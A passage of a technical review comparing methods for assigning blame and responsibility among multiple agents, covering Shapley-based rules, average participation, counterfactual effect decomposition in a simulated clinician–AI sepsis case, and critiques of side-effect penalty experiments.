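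Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and how much money or effort that would have taken. The fishermen might have installed sensors or agreed on fines. If that would have worked and taken little money or effort, the group is very blameworthy, even if nobody wanted to do it. If no two of them speak the same language, the group bears little blame. By this standard, robots that can't communicate are mostly excused for a joint side effect, but a group that includes the warehouse operator is not.

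They use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame. It is the only rule that distributes all the blame, does not depend on the agents' names, and never reduces an agent's share when that agent contributes more to the blame of every group.

A committee of seven illustrates the result. A bill needs four yes votes to pass, and it fails because five members vote no. Voter 1 believes that each of the others had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believes that n members applying pressure could have raised everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000. The other rows each change one detail.

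| Voter | Difference from voter 1 | Group's blame | Voter's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | the others start at 40 percent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Voter 6 gets some blame despite voting yes, because she could have put pressure on the others. Voter 3 thinks the group could have done less than voter 1 thinks it could, but her own blame is slightly higher than voter 1's, since her vote matters more when pressure is weak. Each row uses that voter's own beliefs, so the last column doesn't add up to any single total. To divide one penalty, a designer would have to choose one set of beliefs for everyone.

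Some philosophers think group blame can't always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose taste comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a fixed amount contributed by each. The law doesn't always divide blame either. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the liable parties, who must then try to get some of the money back from the others.

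### Blame for a team's shortfall

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that act over many steps. It divides the shortfall, the expected return of the best joint policy minus that of the team's actual policy. If the return included a penalty for side effects, the shortfall would include avoidable harm. Harm that even the best policy causes would not count, whereas RECON divides the penalty for such harm among the robots.

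They require that an agent's blame never increase when it improves the team's result while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement. For example, two robots earn 10 if robot 1 uses the left corridor and robot 2 the right, 4 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they use the same one. Robot 2 mistakenly goes left.

| | Robot 1 also goes left | Robot 1 goes right |
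|---|---|---|
| Team's return | 0 | 4 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 6 |
| Robot 1's blame, marginal contribution | 4 | 0 |
| Robot 1's blame, Shapley value | 2 | 3 |

Robot 1 gains 4 points for the team by moving right, out of the way, but its Shapley blame goes up. Half of that blame depends on what robot 1 could add after robot 2 had corrected its own mistake. Robot 1 would then have to change corridors to gain the last 6 points, whereas it would already be in the right place if it had gone left. When used as an incentive, the Shapley value therefore discourages an agent from adapting to its teammates' errors.

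Marginal contribution here means what an agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The researchers also consider the Banzhaf index, which weights all groups equally when averaging an agent's contributions, and a new rule called average participation. For every group of agents, average participation calculates how much the group could have gained by changing its policies together and divides this equally among the members who make a difference to some group. It then averages each agent's shares over all groups. Average participation would lower robot 1's blame from 3 to 1 when the robot moves out of the way.

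| Rule | Distributes the whole shortfall | Never distributes more | No blame for agents who make no difference | Better results never raise an agent's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | yes | no |
| Average participation | no | yes | yes | only if the same agents still make a difference |

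Some gaps in the table are unavoidable. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can at once distribute the whole shortfall, treat equal agents equally, give no blame to agents who make no difference, and never blame an agent more for getting better results. RECON distributes the whole penalty but blames the robot with the small shelf.

A test with four agents shows how much blame each rule distributes. The team succeeds only if at least m agents choose a certain action, and none of them does. With m = 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so marginal contribution distributes four times the shortfall. With m = 2, it distributes nothing. The Shapley value always distributes exactly the shortfall. By its formula, average participation distributes all of the shortfall when m = 1 but only a fifteenth when m = 4, so it assigns the least blame when success requires the most coordination.

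An investigator may also have to estimate how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a requirement that uncertainty about the agents' policies should never increase anyone's blame. It was inspired by the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Using a single best estimate of the policies typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A safer method gives each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would justify, but it leaves more of the shortfall unexplained. Under this method, marginal contribution soon assigned no blame. Average participation stayed closest to its results under full information, while the Shapley value distributed more blame in total.

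### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent's action can do harm mainly because of how other agents respond to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) separates this part of an action's effect from the part that passes through the environment. This helps to identify what caused a harm, but the method explains one action at a time and does not set penalties.

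Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI system. The AI recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. In one run, the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, it would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

To find how much of the effect passes through the agents, the method keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the alternative. Their changed actions account for 45.6 percent of the effect. The remaining 54.4 percent is the environment's part, which comes from the patient's changed condition. If the environment's part is instead calculated separately, with everyone's later actions held fixed, the two parts may not add up to the total. The Shapley value then divides the agents' part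 between the clinician and the AI.

The division matters for blame because a clinician can be expected to know how a drug affects a patient but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will react. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in this example should then bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the action rather than all of it.

They also analysed 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments, each of which would have made success much more likely. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's parts separately, the sum differed from the agents' total by up to 95 percent, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to that total. The clinician's share fell to zero as the simulated clinician came to trust the AI completely, because a clinician who never overrides the AI has no further influence on the treatment.

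In a gridworld, a language model told two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending that robot to the green delivery point. The robot received all of the agents' part and the language model none, because the language model's instructions could not change the environment directly. This result would be awkward in a system where one agent gives orders and others carry them out.

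The method needs a causal model that can predict what would have happened in a particular run. Data cannot provide such a model without further assumptions. The experiments involved only a few agents and a few dozen steps.

### Tests on side effects

Of the rules compared here, only RECON and an adapted difference reward have results on side effects. The sepsis and gridworld studies measured failed treatment and delivery rewards, respectively, and the 2021 study measured lost team return. The definitions of responsibility and blameworthiness are illustrated with worked examples rather than experiments.

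As printed, the adapted difference reward that Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested subtracts the highest joint penalty among the robot's alternatives, which is not the standard formula. In the corridor it gives 4.05 for each large shelf and −2.88 for the small one. The negative value amounts to a bonus for not carrying a large shelf. The method's poor result on the two TurtleBots is therefore weak evidence against difference rewards in general. A more useful comparison would include the standard version and the Shapley value, which would take little computation for their penalty.

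*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a larger system that logs agents' actions, detects violations of set rules, assigns responsibility and intervenes. It reduced violations in 96 percent of the simulated conditions, by a median of 11.9 percent. These figures need caution because the preprint defines responsibility in two ways and gives the median delay before detection as 71 steps in one place and 9 in another. The violations were also breaches of rules written in advance, such as requesting too much of a shared resource, not harms the designers had overlooked.

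In a resource-sharing game with 50 agents, the system reduced the violation rate from 75.4 percent to 62.6 percent. Penalties in proportion to responsibility failed as an incentive when used alone, leaving the rate at 75.4 percent, while restricting the actions of the agents held responsible reduced it to 62.7 percent. Assigning blame therefore helped in this game only because the system could then restrict the agents it blamed.
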